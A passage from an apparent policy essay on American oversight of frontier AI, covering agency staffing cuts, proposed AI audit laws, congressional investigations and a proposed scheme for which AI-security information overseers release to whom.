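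CISA may also lack the staff to oversee these systems. It has lost nearly a third of its workforce since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people to replace some of the nearly 1,000 who had left. Several members of Congress have asked GAO to study the effect of the cuts.

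Congress is considering a stronger law, the revised FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that it would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. The act would apply to the companies that hold the models, but its audits would not cover a hospital's permissions. A separate proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would let the government halt the deployment of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. That would fill the largest gap in the American bodies' powers, though officials would need to be bound by the kind of deadlines and court review that Conner wants for export controls.

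Congress can also investigate directly. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised hearings and subpoenas on AI companies' safety incidents. A subpoena can force a company to produce records it would not show a voluntary auditor. But committees have few technical staff, and their members may focus on subjects that embarrass the other party. A new bipartisan House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

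In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees that Congress needed to strengthen the country's institutions. Restoring CAISI's public reports and giving it a permanent head would be a cheap first step, because neither requires a new agency.

### What can an overseer publish?

Some information about AI security systems would help attackers. When the Pentagon's weapons testing office took its reports off the public internet, an official gave a similar reason, saying that enemies could use AI to combine many documents into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics suspect the department wanted less scrutiny, since it had already cut the office's staff by about 74%. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

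The official's worry is reasonable for a report that explains how to defeat a missile, but much less so for a model's overall test results. UK AISI published how often GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, and the median time and cost for its successor. None of those figures helps a criminal break into a hospital. They might persuade him to steal access to the model, but the developer's advertising would do the same. The hospital's managers, however, learn from the figures that they may need better defences.

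A sensible policy would separate information by how it could be used:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Who decides, by what criteria, and how many models they reviewed, delayed or rejected | Everyone, immediately |
| A model's overall results and the conditions of the test | Everyone, when the model is released |
| A flaw in a product or in a model's safeguards | The people who can fix it, then everyone once a repair is ready |
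| The exact test tasks | Cleared assessors and a second government laboratory; everyone after testers stop using them |
| Working exploits and intelligence sources | Only cleared overseers, judges and legislators who need them |

The US government's unpublished review process for new models fails the first row.

Someone independent of an intelligence agency needs to see the secrets it keeps. In the United States this would normally be the congressional intelligence committees, but they may not always get the information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence stopped sending reports to Congress twice in about 18 months, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*. A law could set a deadline for each report and require that a copy go to an inspector general at the same time, so that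 no single office could block both copies.

Even a secret investigation can give a victim useful answers. A reviewer with security clearance could read the full record of the operation that shut down the clinic's server, then tell the clinic only that a US contractor was responsible and where to claim for repairs. The clinic would not need to know which gang was the target or how the contractor got in.
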